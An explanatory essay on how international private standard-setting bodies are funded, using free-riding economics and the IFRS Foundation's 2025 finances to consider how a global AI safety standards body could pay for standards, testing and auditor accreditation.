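# How international private standard-setting bodies are funded, and how a global AI safety standards body could be

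## What private standard-setting bodies are and what they spend money on

A private standard-setter is a non-governmental body that writes rules or technical specifications for others to follow. Such bodies set the dimensions of shipping containers and bank cards. They also write the accounting rules used in company reports in most of the world, and they now write rules for artificial intelligence. They are funded by donations, membership fees, charges on an industry, sales, and money that governments choose to pass to them. They cannot levy taxes, and in most cases no law requires anyone to pay them.

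Private standard-setting bodies have mostly spent modest sums, because their work has mostly consisted of people meeting to agree on a text. An AI safety body may need more. If it tests advanced models itself, as well as writing the standards for testing them, it will need computers and engineers that few organisations can afford.

### Standards, regulations and treaties

Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Its drafters must reach consensus, and a recognised body must approve it. In standard-setting, consensus means that no important party sustains an objection on an important issue, which is weaker than unanimity but still slow to reach.

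That definition does not say whether compliance is mandatory. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty among the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), defines standards as voluntary and calls mandatory ones technical regulations. The treaty also omits the consensus requirement, so a rulebook that a handful of companies agree among themselves can count as a standard if a recognised body approves it.

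Everyday usage of "standards" is looser than the WTO's. In November 2026 the Australian government announced "AI Standards" for companies at the frontier of the technology. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plan includes a new regulator and "significant penalties". In the WTO's vocabulary these are planned technical regulations. The regulator enforcing them would be a national public authority, which gets its powers from statute and can usually count on the state for its budget.

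Treaty organisations also belong to governments, but to many at once. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes the formal ones as bodies that states establish through a constituent document, such as the WTO and the World Health Organization. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, matters most for technical standards. States that join a treaty organisation normally accept a duty under international law to contribute to its budget. Governments have no such duty to the IEC or the larger International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Both are private institutions in which national delegations vote as equals, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). However, some of the national bodies that sit in ISO, including China's, are government agencies.

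Statutory financing, which is income that the law requires someone to pay to a standard-setting body, separates the bodies with secure money from the rest. In the United States, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes listed companies pay for the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes American accounting rules. International bodies have a harder time getting statutory financing, because a legislature can impose a payment only within its own territory.

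### How a voluntary document comes to bind

People pay for private standards mainly because many are hard to ignore, especially when legislation relies on them. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements in general terms, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC (the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation), to work out the detail in "harmonised standards". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each published standard against the Act and, if the text reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that it counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirement unless somebody shows otherwise.

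The first AI standard completed this process in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The reference in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure, are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act if they apply the standard, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A provider may still prove compliance in its own way, but few will choose to because they would have to argue their case from scratch.

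Unfinished work in private standards committees can also delay a law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so that harmonised standards and other supporting measures could be ready first. Such influence attracts scrutiny, and in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

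Under trade law, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also generally calls on governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, but it excuses developing countries from using standards that do not suit their needs. The treaty covers goods but not services, so it is unclear how far it applies to AI that customers use over the internet.

A regulator can give a standard force without a legislature writing it into law. Securities regulators did this by accepting company accounts that follow the international accounting standards of the IFRS Foundation, a private body. California is trying something similar with AI auditors. AB 1405, a law of September 2026, requires them to register with a state agency and submit an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),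 the US government's measurement institute. A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors reuse work they did under frameworks such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, once they have checked for gaps. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The remaining pressure is commercial. A hospital can write a standard into its purchasing contracts, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that has no certificate. Courts strengthen the incentive, because under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the company's audit is relevant to the case, though not decisive. Mondaq advises investors to check a company's audit record before they invest. The law is very new, so this advice is better evidence of what lawyers expect than of what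 investors already do.

### What an AI safety standard contains, and who writes one

EN 18286 is a standard about how a company organises itself. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as turning legal requirements into practical processes that an outsider can verify. It covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Other standards define terminology, methods of measurement, the performance a product must reach in tests, or how systems connect to each other.

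Standards for the most capable models are rarer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that it would cover testing before release, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors.

A test protocol might cover a single ability, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. It would have to specify which version of the model the testers receive, whether its safeguards are switched on, what tools and how much computing time the model may use, how many attempts count, and the score at which the developer must add protections before release. If the protocol leaves any of these unspecified, two honest laboratories can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

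An incident-reporting rule defines which events developers must report, how soon, to whom, and with what information. Some governments already require reports. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires certain developers to report critical safety incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and the Australian plan includes rapid mandatory notification. A common standard could let a company describe an event the same way to every authority.

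California's AB 1405 illustrates what a standard for auditor qualifications might contain. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who held material responsibility for the audited matter at that company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

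Several bodies now write AI standards. ISO and IEC run a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42, with 48 participating national members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee of more than 300 experts. The ITU also publishes AI standards, as does the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose participants come disproportionately from the United States. Companies also work through industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that, as of 2024, these efforts had concentrated on terminology and on AI in general, with much less work on the dangers of the most capable models.

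### What the money pays for

Writing a standard costs a body less than any other task it can take on, because most of the experts on its committees draw their salaries from the companies, universities and agencies that send them. The body pays for a secretariat, editors, meetings and ballots. Its accounts leave out what the employers pay, so standards look cheaper to produce than they are.

Standards need continual maintenance. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, although a committee can start sooner. CEN and CENELEC have already had to make an exception to their procedure for AI. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote, but in October 2025 they decided to skip the vote on certain AI standards if the enquiry went well. The committee then holds comments from the enquiry for the next version, which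 it starts work on immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They describe the measure as exceptional and temporary. It gets standards published sooner by moving part of the writing into maintenance, which still needs staff.

Testing costs more for a structural reason. Suppose a body keeps *D* documents current at a cost of *w* each per year, and also tests *M* models, each with *r* new releases a year. If one full round of tests takes computing power worth *c* and engineers' time worth *h*, then

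annual cost = *D* × *w* + *M* × *r* × (*c* + *h*).

When developers release twice as many models, the second term doubles while the first barely changes. Both *c* and *h* are also high for frontier AI. Models do not behave identically each time, so testers must repeat long tasks many times, and AI companies compete to hire the engineers who can draw out a model's hidden abilities.

Even a government may struggle with this. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some of the people planning the new industry authority believe the US Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. They want their own body to run additional evaluations, so they are not neutral judges of the government's. Still, a private body that relies on voluntary income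 would face the same costs with fewer resources.

A body can avoid most of that expense by accrediting auditors, which is an exception to the general rise in cost. The body checks that auditors are competent and independent, and the auditors do the testing and bill the developers. The body still has to keep a register, make periodic checks and handle complaints. The total cost to the industry may be no lower, but much less of it passes through the body's budget.

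A body that enforces its standards must pay for investigators, lawyers, hearings and appeals, and a firm that loses its certificate may sue. The body cannot plan its caseload, which depends on how companies behave, and a well-funded opponent can make one case very expensive. A private body also needs authority over the firms it punishes, either from a contract they signed as members or from a law. Stan notes that the enforcement powers of the planned industry authority remain undefined. Those powers will affect its budget as much as its ability to discipline firms.

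### Five kinds of income

Private standard-setters cover these costs from five kinds of income, and most use more than one. ISO, for example, collects fees from its members and earns royalties on its standards, most of which are paywalled. In the table below, a levy is a charge, set by a formula, on all firms of a defined class. It may be voluntary or compulsory, and a levy made compulsory by law is statutory financing. Delegated public funding is money a government gives a private body to write standards that serve a public purpose.

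| Kind of income | Who pays | Why they pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | Companies, foundations, public authorities | They want the standards to exist, or want the goodwill; they get no membership right in return | Donations to the IFRS Foundation |
| Membership fees | Companies, national standards bodies, individuals | They gain a vote, a seat in working groups or early sight of drafts | Annual fees of ISO's national members |
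| Levies | Every firm in a defined class, by formula | A law or an industry agreement requires it | The charge on US listed companies for the Financial Accounting Standards Board |
| Earned revenue | Users of standards, licences, certificates or other services | They need the document or the certificate for their business | ISO's and IEC's sales of standards |
| Delegated public funding | Governments | They need technical rules for a public purpose and lack the experts to write them | European Commission grants to CEN and CENELEC |

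## Free-riding: why those who benefit from a standard may not pay for it

Any of the five kinds of income can fall short because a firm often benefits from a standard whether or not it has helped to pay for it. Economists call benefiting without paying a share of the cost "free-riding". Free-riding does not require bad faith, since a company may want the standard, believe that it is worth far more than it costs, and still do best by letting others pay.

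### Public goods, club goods and standards

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop non-payers from using. National defence comes close. A loaf of bread has neither property, since two people cannot eat the same loaf and the baker can refuse to give it to someone who doesn't pay. Club goods fall in between, because members can share them without using them up but can also exclude outsiders.

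Paul Samuelson, an American economist, gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts that critics attacked it on several grounds, but public goods now appear in almost every textbook. Samuelson defined these goods by shared use. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) instead called a good collective if nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest of a group once one member has it. Olson's test matters more for a standard-setter's budget, because a body can charge for something that many firms use at once if it can exclude those that do not pay.

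Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share a good that is neither purely private nor purely public. As more people join a swimming pool, each member pays less, but the pool eventually becomes crowded. Fraser and Hollander, in *On Membership in Clubs*, define club goods as shared facilities that are closed to outsiders and prone to congestion. Their examples include the telephone system and trunk roads.

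Economists used to class the standards of formal bodies such as ISO as public goods. Bunduchi, Williams and Graham (2004), in *Between public and private*, trace that view partly to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued that standards lower the cost of doing business for everybody. But Kindleberger titled his 1983 article "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods", and the other two categories have also proved useful. Bunduchi and colleagues note that private consortia, in which companies write standards outside the formal bodies, have since made commercial interests more prominent. Tassey (1999), in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, more cautiously describes standards as a form of infrastructure with considerable public-good content.

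How public a good is depends partly on people's choices. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* notes that intellectual property law makes some knowledge exclusive, while governments make basic education public by design. ISO makes a standard exclusive by putting it behind a paywall. Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (1968) argues that no real good meets the strict definition of a public good, and that the theory applies to anything a group decides to supply jointly. His example is a fire station that serves two householders on the same terms but protects the nearer one better. A standard can likewise be open to all firms but worth much more to some than to others.

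An AI safety standard supplies several goods. Any number of firms can read the text without using it up. Copyright can make the text a club good, but only imperfectly, because readers can tell others what it requires. Certificates and seats on the drafting committee are easy to withhold, and the committee also works less well as it gets crowded. Olson cites research by John James at a large bank, where the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. The lower risk of an accident is a public good because it protects even people who have never heard of the standard, and no standard-setter could exclude them.

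### A game with five firms

The problem takes only a few symbols to set out. A standard costs *C* and has *n* beneficiaries, and firm *i* would gain *b*ᵢ from it. Suppose that

Σ*b*ᵢ > *C*, but *b*ᵢ < *C* for every firm.

The standard is then worth its cost to the group, but no firm would pay for it alone. Each firm decides separately how much to contribute. If the contributions reach *C*, the body writes the standard and each firm gets its benefit minus what it paid. Otherwise the body returns the money and no firm benefits.

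Suppose five firms would each gain 20 from a standard that costs 60. Their combined gain is 100, which leaves a surplus of 40. If they split the cost equally, each pays 12 and comes out 8 ahead. But a firm that expects the other four to cover the whole bill, at 15 each, can keep its full 20 by paying nothing. A firm that expects nobody else to pay will also pay nothing, because it would have to spend 60 to gain 20. A firm has reason to pay its 12 only if it thinks the standard will fail without that money.

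The outcome is therefore stable if all five pay 12 or if nobody pays, because in either case none of them gains by changing its decision alone. Olson called the result in groups of this size indeterminate, and compared such groups with an industry of a few large companies, each watching what the others do.

The prospects are worse if quality rises gradually with funding. This is closer to how a standard-setter works, since a body with less money usually does less work rather than none. Suppose benefits are proportional to spending. Each unit spent then yields 100/60, or about 1.67, spread over five firms, so the firm that pays it gets back 0.33. Each firm therefore loses money by contributing, whatever the others do. All five contribute nothing, and each forgoes the gain of 8 it could have had.

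Free-riding also depends on the number of firms. If the five firms were replaced by 500 that would gain 0.2 each, the total benefit would still be 100, and an equal share of the cost would be only 0.12. If one firm did not pay, the body would have 59.88 instead of 60, and nobody would cancel a standard over that. Olson called such groups latent. No member's payment makes a noticeable difference, so none has a reason to pay, even if all agree that the standard is worth having. Larger groups also cost more to organise.

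Olson's best evidence is that no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and a common culture and supply law and order that everyone needs. The comparison does not fit standard-setters perfectly, because they may have a few dozen potential payers instead of millions. For a body that serves only frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, the five-firm game is a better guide than Olson's account of the latent group.

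### When one beneficiary pays for everyone

Now raise one firm's benefit from 20 to 70 and leave the other four at 20. The large firm can pay the whole 60 and still gain 10. The others gain 20 each and pay nothing. Olson's condition for this outcome is

*F*ᵢ > *C* / *V*,

where *V* is the group's total benefit and *F*ᵢ is the fraction of it that goes to firm *i*. Here *V* is 150, so the large firm's fraction is 0.47 and the cost is 0.40 of the total. Among the five equal firms the fraction was 0.20 and the cost 0.60, so none would pay alone.

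Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He thought it might explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the costs of the United Nations and NATO. In the example, the large firm pays 60 but would pay only 28 if costs were shared in proportion to benefit. It could threaten to withdraw unless the others contribute, but they may not believe it, since it would lose its own gain of 10. Olson added that this simple calculation overstates the imbalance, because a member that has already spent heavily values its remaining money more, while members that have paid nothing can better afford to buy a little extra.

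The large firm also stops paying too early. Suppose a further round of work costs 30 and would bring the large firm 28 and each of the four others 8. The group would gain 60, twice the cost, but the large firm would not pay, because it would lose 2. A standard with one big sponsor may therefore exist but be less thorough than its users would like.

### Paying and complying are separate decisions

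The discussion so far has covered only who pays for the standard. Whether a firm follows it is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

| What the firm does | Effect on the standard-setter's budget | Effect on the risk the firm creates |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and complies | Adds income | Reduces it |
| Complies without paying | Adds nothing | Reduces it |
| Pays without complying | Adds income | Leaves it unchanged |
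| Neither pays nor complies | Adds nothing | Leaves it unchanged |

Free-riding ordinarily means using a standard without paying for it, as many countries do with the IFRS Foundation's accounting standards. This reduces the standards body's income but still spreads the standard. Paying without complying is harder to spot. A firm might contribute to gain goodwill or a committee seat and then ignore the standard, and the body's finances would look healthy even though the firm's products were no safer. A firm that neither pays nor complies leaves the public exposed to the risk and can undercut competitors that spend money on precautions.

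Compliance also poses a collective problem. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes standards that limit harm to others from standards that connect a network. The first kind creates a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating although all would do better if everyone cooperated. The harm is an externality, conventionally treated as a mismatch between private and social valuations (Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Externalities and Public Goods*). *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that the market fails to price the costs that a risky system can impose on outsiders.

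A safety body has reason to give non-payers access to its standard, since they make everyone safer by complying, but this applies only to some firms. Suppose complying costs a firm *k* and brings it benefits worth *r* from extra sales, cheaper insurance and fewer accidents of its own. If the standard is free, the firm complies when *r* > *k*. If the body charges a fee *f* for access, the firm complies only when *r* > *k* + *f*.

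Suppose complying with a standard costs a firm 10, brings it a benefit of 12 and prevents 15 in expected harm to other people. If access to the standard is free, the firm complies and gains 2. A fee of 5 would turn that gain into a loss of 3, so the firm would not comply. The standard-setter would collect nothing, and the firm and the public together would be 17 worse off. But a firm with a benefit of 20 would pay the fee and comply, and one with a benefit of 8 would not comply even if access were free. The fee reduces safety only among firms whose benefit is between 10 and 15, and a standard-setter will rarely know which firms those are.

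Free access also does no good if it leaves nobody to pay for writing the standard. A body can reduce this conflict between access and funding by publishing the text for free and charging for other things, such as votes or certificates. Charging for certificates leaves some of the conflict in place, because the extra sales from complying may depend on having a certificate, and a firm that cannot afford one then has less reason to comply. But the fee pays for someone to check compliance, and without a check the public has only the firm's word that the risk has fallen.

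### What can make beneficiaries pay

If the body in the five-firm example can refuse the standard to any firm that does not pay 12, each firm will pay, because it makes a net gain of 8 by paying and gets nothing otherwise. For this to work, the body has to control something that firms need and cannot copy or get elsewhere. Werle (2000), in *Institutional aspects of standardization*, argues that speed, exclusiveness and cost influence which organisation firms turn to, so a body that charges too much may lose its work to a competitor. A uniform fee can also drive out firms that would benefit from the standard. If the five firms would gain 30, 30, 20, 16 and 4 before paying, the total is still 100, but the firm that gains 4 will leave rather than pay 12. The other four must then pay 15 each, and the firm that left goes without a standard it could have used at no extra cost to anyone.

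Governments can instead force firms to contribute. By Olson's definition, a penalty is coercive only if it leaves a firm worse off than paying would have, so a fine of 5 will not make a firm contribute 12. The authority must also be able to collect from every important beneficiary, which a single country rarely can for an international standard. Compulsory payments also don't show that firms value the work, as voluntary ones do, so a levy can raise 60 for a standard worth 40.

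A body without legal powers can reserve some benefits for those who pay. Olson called these benefits selective incentives, and argued that large lobbies attract members through their other services rather than their political victories. A standard-setter might offer training, early drafts or cheaper audits. In a large group, one firm's payment has no noticeable effect on the standard, so the incentive must be worth more to the firm than the whole payment. The incentive must also bring in more than it costs to supply, and it fails if someone else sells the same service for less.

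Outsiders can also reward compliance. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who fitted new roofs and made other improvements in response to rising insurance premiums, and they expect insurers, auditors, buyers and investors to put similar pressure on AI companies. An insurer cares about the roof regardless of who paid to write the building code. This pressure encourages compliance, but it raises money for the standard-setter only if the insurer asks for a certificate that the standard-setter sells.

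Conditional pledges are meant to make every payment decisive. Suppose the five firms each promise 12, on the condition that nobody owes anything unless all five sign. A firm that signs can expect to gain 8, while one that refuses ends the plan and gains nothing. Olson considered a scheme like this for large groups and rejected it. If the plan can go ahead without some members, each hopes to be left out, and if it needs everyone, any member can hold out for a bribe. In the example, a holdout could make the other four cover its 12 and then demand up to 20 more, which would leave them with no gain.

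Olson's objection is weaker with five firms than with 500. It depends on a holdout being able to reopen the bargain, so organisers can weaken it by fixing the terms and deadline in advance, provided the firms believe the organisers will abandon the plan if any firm refuses. The plan also works only if every firm gains more than it pledges. If one of the five values the standard at 10 and is asked to pay 12, it will refuse, and the other four will not get the standard.

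Matching works on the price of contributing. A donor, perhaps a foundation or a government, adds *m* for every unit that a firm pays. In the version of the game where money buys quality gradually, a firm gets back *b*ᵢ/*C* for each unit spent, so with matching it comes out ahead if (1 + *m*) × *b*ᵢ/*C* > 1, or

*m* > *C*/*b*ᵢ − 1.

For five firms that each benefit by 20, the donor has to add more than 2 for every 1 the firms contribute, so it pays over 40 of the 60. For the 500 small firms, it would have to add more than 299 for every 1. Matching therefore suits a small group whose members each have a large stake, though it is expensive even then. The donor must also be ready to let the project fail, since firms that expect the donor to fill any gap will wait for it to do so.

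Charging each party in proportion to its benefit addresses a different failure, the tendency to buy too little. Under that rule, the firm with a benefit of 70 pays 28 of the original 60, and the others pay 8 each. For the further round of work costing 30, it pays 14 and they pay 4 each, so all five now want the work that the large firm would not buy alone. Olson argued that members will voluntarily provide the best amount for the group only if each member's share of any additional cost equals its share of the additional benefit. He gave the example of a tenant farmer who buys all the fertiliser but keeps only part of the crop, and so uses too little fertiliser.

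Buchanan saw a similar purpose in clubs. *James Buchanan*, a retrospective in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes them as a way to charge each person an individual price for a shared good, so that everyone pays exactly what they want to pay. In practice, a standard-setter cannot observe how much each firm wants to pay, and a firm that knows its bill depends on its answer will understate its benefit. The body has to base its charges on something measurable, such as revenue, which tracks the benefit only roughly. A firm can still refuse to pay a fair share, so proportional charging also needs exclusion, compulsion or some other incentive.

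### Why some firms take part anyway

Many companies send engineers to standards meetings at their own expense, which a simple account of free-riding does not easily explain. In *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, Besen and Saloner (1988) explain much of this by considering how much each firm gains from having any common standard and how much it cares which one is adopted.

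Firms gain more from a common standard when there are network effects, meaning that something becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, as a telephone does. If firms also care little about the standard's details, they mostly need to coordinate, and once they agree, none gains by deviating. Besen and Saloner give the example of early American carmakers, which were numerous and struggled with incompatible parts. Many paid to take part in standard-setting because they needed the others to use the same specifications.

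Users may have a strong reason to adopt a standard but little reason to fund it. When the gain to each user is small, as with weights and measures or timekeeping, everyone may want a standard but nobody may find it worthwhile to develop one. Governments usually have to step in. Besen and Saloner noticed that agreement should be easiest where no firm can gain a competitive advantage, but the temptation to free-ride is also greatest there.

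Competitive advantage gives firms a reason to take part in standard-setting. Buthe (2010) observes in *Standards for Global Markets* that producers often care about the specifications in a product standard because a firm whose technology becomes the standard can avoid the cost of redesigning its products. When companies badly need a common standard but disagree about which one to adopt, Besen and Saloner expect them all to take part eagerly, form coalitions and offer each other payments. In the 1980s, European computer manufacturers joined with two American companies to promote a common version of the Unix operating system, partly to stop IBM from imposing its own.

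Eager participants do not always want the work to succeed. The software company Ashton-Tate tried to prevent its database language from becoming an industry standard because compatible products would have helped its competitors. Besen and Saloner also describe how participants can stall a committee by introducing new proposals and leaving others too little time to study them. Such a company may harm the standard more than a free-rider does, even if it pays its fees promptly.

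In AI safety, network effects are likely to help most with shared terminology and a common form for reporting incidents. They help less with costly tests, because a company has little commercial reason to want its competitors to use the same test for dangerous abilities unless regulators or customers insist on comparable results. A developer does have reason to care about the score at which it must delay a release, and it may pay for the committee that sets that score in order to influence it. The public has at least as much interest in the score, but it is a latent group of billions, and hardly any of them will pay for a seat on the committee.

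## Voluntary contributions from countries, companies and foundations

Donors get no vote or committee seat in return for a voluntary contribution, but they may get goodwill, and a donor country may even get one of the standard-setter's offices. A jurisdictional contribution is money that a country's authorities pay to an international standard-setter or collect for it from the country's companies. Standard-setters say "jurisdiction" rather than "country" because their payers include Hong Kong and the European Union. Seed funding is time-limited money that pays for a body's creation and first years.

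The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards apply in most of the world, has relied on voluntary contributions for 25 years. It raises tens of millions of pounds a year without the power to compel payment, but most of the jurisdictions that use its standards pay nothing.

### From donations to national schemes

The Foundation began in February 2001 as a non-profit corporation, registered in Delaware and run from London. Its International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting standards. In 2021 the Foundation added the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for what companies tell investors about risks such as climate change. Trustees appoint the members of both boards and raise the money. A Monitoring Board of public authorities approves new trustees and oversees their work.

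In its early years the Foundation, then called the IASC Foundation, was funded mainly by donations from large companies and accounting firms, with smaller sums from central banks and other public bodies. It could raise this money quickly because it had to persuade only a limited number of donors. But any of them could stop giving, and the accounting firms were helping to pay for rules that their own clients had to follow. In the second half of the 2000s the trustees began asking countries to organise their own funding schemes, which would spread the cost over more companies and put a public authority or national accounting body between the payer and the board.

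The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, agreed in 2007 to accept foreign companies' IFRS accounts, and its rule included a separate section on the IASB's funding. A later SEC roadmap for letting American companies use the standards listed the Foundation's "Accountability and Funding" among the milestones to reach first.

National schemes did not entirely replace the old donors. The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms, as giving $865,652 each, presumably an agreed amount. Together with three smaller payers in the same category, they gave £3.4 million, about 9% of all contributions. The profession's total share is higher, because the big firms' local practices also pay through the Canadian, German and Korean schemes. The four firms also buy licences from the Foundation.

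### Where the money came from in 2025

The IFRS Foundation's income in 2025 was £66.1 million. Contributions made up 60%, and the rest was earned revenue, mostly from licensing intellectual property. Each contributor chooses which board to support, so the Foundation can report the two boards' income separately.

| Source of income in 2025 | IASB (accounting) | ISSB (sustainability) |
|---|---|---|
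| Jurisdictions, including seed funding | £13.5m (48%) | £14.3m (38%) |
| Earned revenue | £12.2m (43%) | £14.4m (38%) |
| Philanthropies | £0.04m (under 1%) | £6.6m (17%) |
| Companies and others | £2.6m (9%) | £2.5m (7%) |
| Total | £28.3m | £37.8m |

The ISSB is newer than the IASB but has a larger income. Much of the difference comes from charitable foundations, which give the IASB almost nothing. Donors such as the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the IKEA Foundation each gave more than £1 million in 2025. Several of the other American donors work on climate change, which the ISSB's standards cover and the IASB's accounting standards mostly do not.

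Philanthropic money usually comes with conditions. The Foundation won new multi-year grants worth £8.0 million for the ISSB in 2025 but counted only £4.1 million of that as income for the year, because it has to meet performance conditions before it can claim the rest. It also had to pass £750,000 of its grant income on to a partner organisation. The amount available for a standard-setter's salaries may therefore be smaller than the announced grant.

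The IASB had a deficit of £1.4 million and the ISSB a surplus of £2.5 million. The ISSB's surplus came partly from unfilled jobs, and the Foundation expects to lose part of that saving as it recruits. Some contributions for 2024 also arrived late, which raised the 2025 total.

The ISSB's income included £8.1 million of seed funding under agreements due to end in 2026. Without that money, the 2025 surplus would have been a deficit of about £5.6 million, assuming the same costs.

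The agreements are with parties in Canada, China, Germany and Japan, and include commitments on the ISSB's operations and staff in each place. At the end of 2025 the board had 12 members: six worked in Frankfurt, three in Montreal, and one each in Tokyo and Beijing. Only one, in San Francisco, worked outside these four countries. The governments and institutions that provided the seed money got no right to vote on standards, but they gained a visible ISSB presence in their cities, which helps explain why they paid for standards that every country could use.

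In 2024 the IFRS Foundation spent £859,000 on tax, employment and other advice connected with establishing the ISSB and its several locations. Seed funding may also vary from year to year. Contributions for the ISSB fell by 9% in 2025, from £25.8 million to £23.4 million, partly because German public institutions did not repeat an additional grant they had made in 2024.

The ISSB is a closer precedent than the IASB for a global AI safety standards body. A new body has no established users to charge and no track record, so its founders have to find funders who will pay before the standards exist.

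### How countries collect their contributions

The Foundation lists its contributors by jurisdiction, with both boards combined. Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, China, the United States and Japan together accounted for 64% of contributions in 2025. The table below compares these six with some of the other jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Amount in 2025 | How the money reaches the Foundation |
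|---|---|---|
| Canada | £4.9m | The national accountants' body and a coalition of companies, pension funds and regulators |
| United Kingdom | £4.8m | Government departments, a levy system and charitable foundations |
| Germany | £4.5m | Public bodies, a voluntary levy on companies and payments from auditors |
| China | £4.1m | Mainly a system that the Ministry of Finance created |
| United States | £3.7m | Individual companies, charitable foundations and an accountants' body |
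| Japan | £3.2m | A single organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Foundation |
| European Union | £2.6m | The European Commission |
| South Korea | £2.0m, covering two years | A system under the Korea Accounting Institute |
| France | £0.9m | Mainly a voluntary levy through the economy ministry |
| India | £76,205 | One company, Tata Steel |
| Ireland | £7,908 | The central bank |

Germany's arrangements are the easiest to follow because the IFRS Foundation names the companies that contribute. About 70 companies and associations paid a voluntary levy through the Accounting Standards Committee of Germany, the national accounting standard-setter. Deutsche Bank and the investment funds' association gave more than £100,000 each, firms such as Siemens and SAP gave more than £50,000, and dozens of others gave less than £25,000. Auditors paid separately through their own institute. The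 largest German contributor was the economy ministry of Hesse, the state where the ISSB has its Frankfurt office, which gave more than £1 million.

A voluntary levy also leaves gaps. Mercedes-Benz and BMW are on the German list, but Volkswagen is not. The committee can ask companies to contribute, and perhaps embarrass those that don't, but it cannot make them pay. Even so, about 70 payers is a good result for a scheme of this kind, and no single company's withdrawal would do much damage.

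The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates accounting and auditing, runs the British levy. The levy raised between £500,000 and £1 million in 2025, at most about a fifth of total British contributions. The Department for Business and Trade gave more than £1 million, and two charitable foundations gave over £500,000 each. Companies and accounting firms pay France's voluntary levy through its economy ministry, and the Foundation thanks them without naming them. The Foundation does not publish the formulas for any of these schemes, so outsiders cannot tell how a company's size affects what it pays.

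In Japan, one private foundation collects the money and pays it to the IFRS Foundation, which therefore does not have to deal with each Japanese company. But a single decision in Tokyo could remove £3.2 million of funding. Korea's system collects from banks, accounting firms, the financial supervisor and others. Its 2024 contribution arrived late, in March 2025, so the 2025 figure covers two years and is higher than Korea's normal contribution, which is nearer £1 million.

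China's finance ministry paid more than £1 million. The national institute of accountants and the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges paid more than £500,000 each, and large state-owned banks and oil companies gave smaller sums. These payments are voluntary in that the Foundation has no legal claim to them, but a state-owned bank may feel it has little choice when its own government designed the collection system. An international body has no power to tax, but national schemes can give it some of the reliability of tax revenue, though only if governments are willing to back them.

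The European Commission pays from public money, and several EU member states contribute separately. This takes the least organising because nobody has to approach companies, but the payment has to compete with everything else in the budget.

Contributions bear little relation to the size of each country's economy. China gave about 54 times as much as India, although its economy is only about five times as large. Canada gave more than either China or the United States, largely because Canadian governments and companies had agreed to support the ISSB in Montreal. Where a country has no scheme, its contribution can depend on a single company, as in Spain, where one bank, BBVA, gave the whole £76,500.

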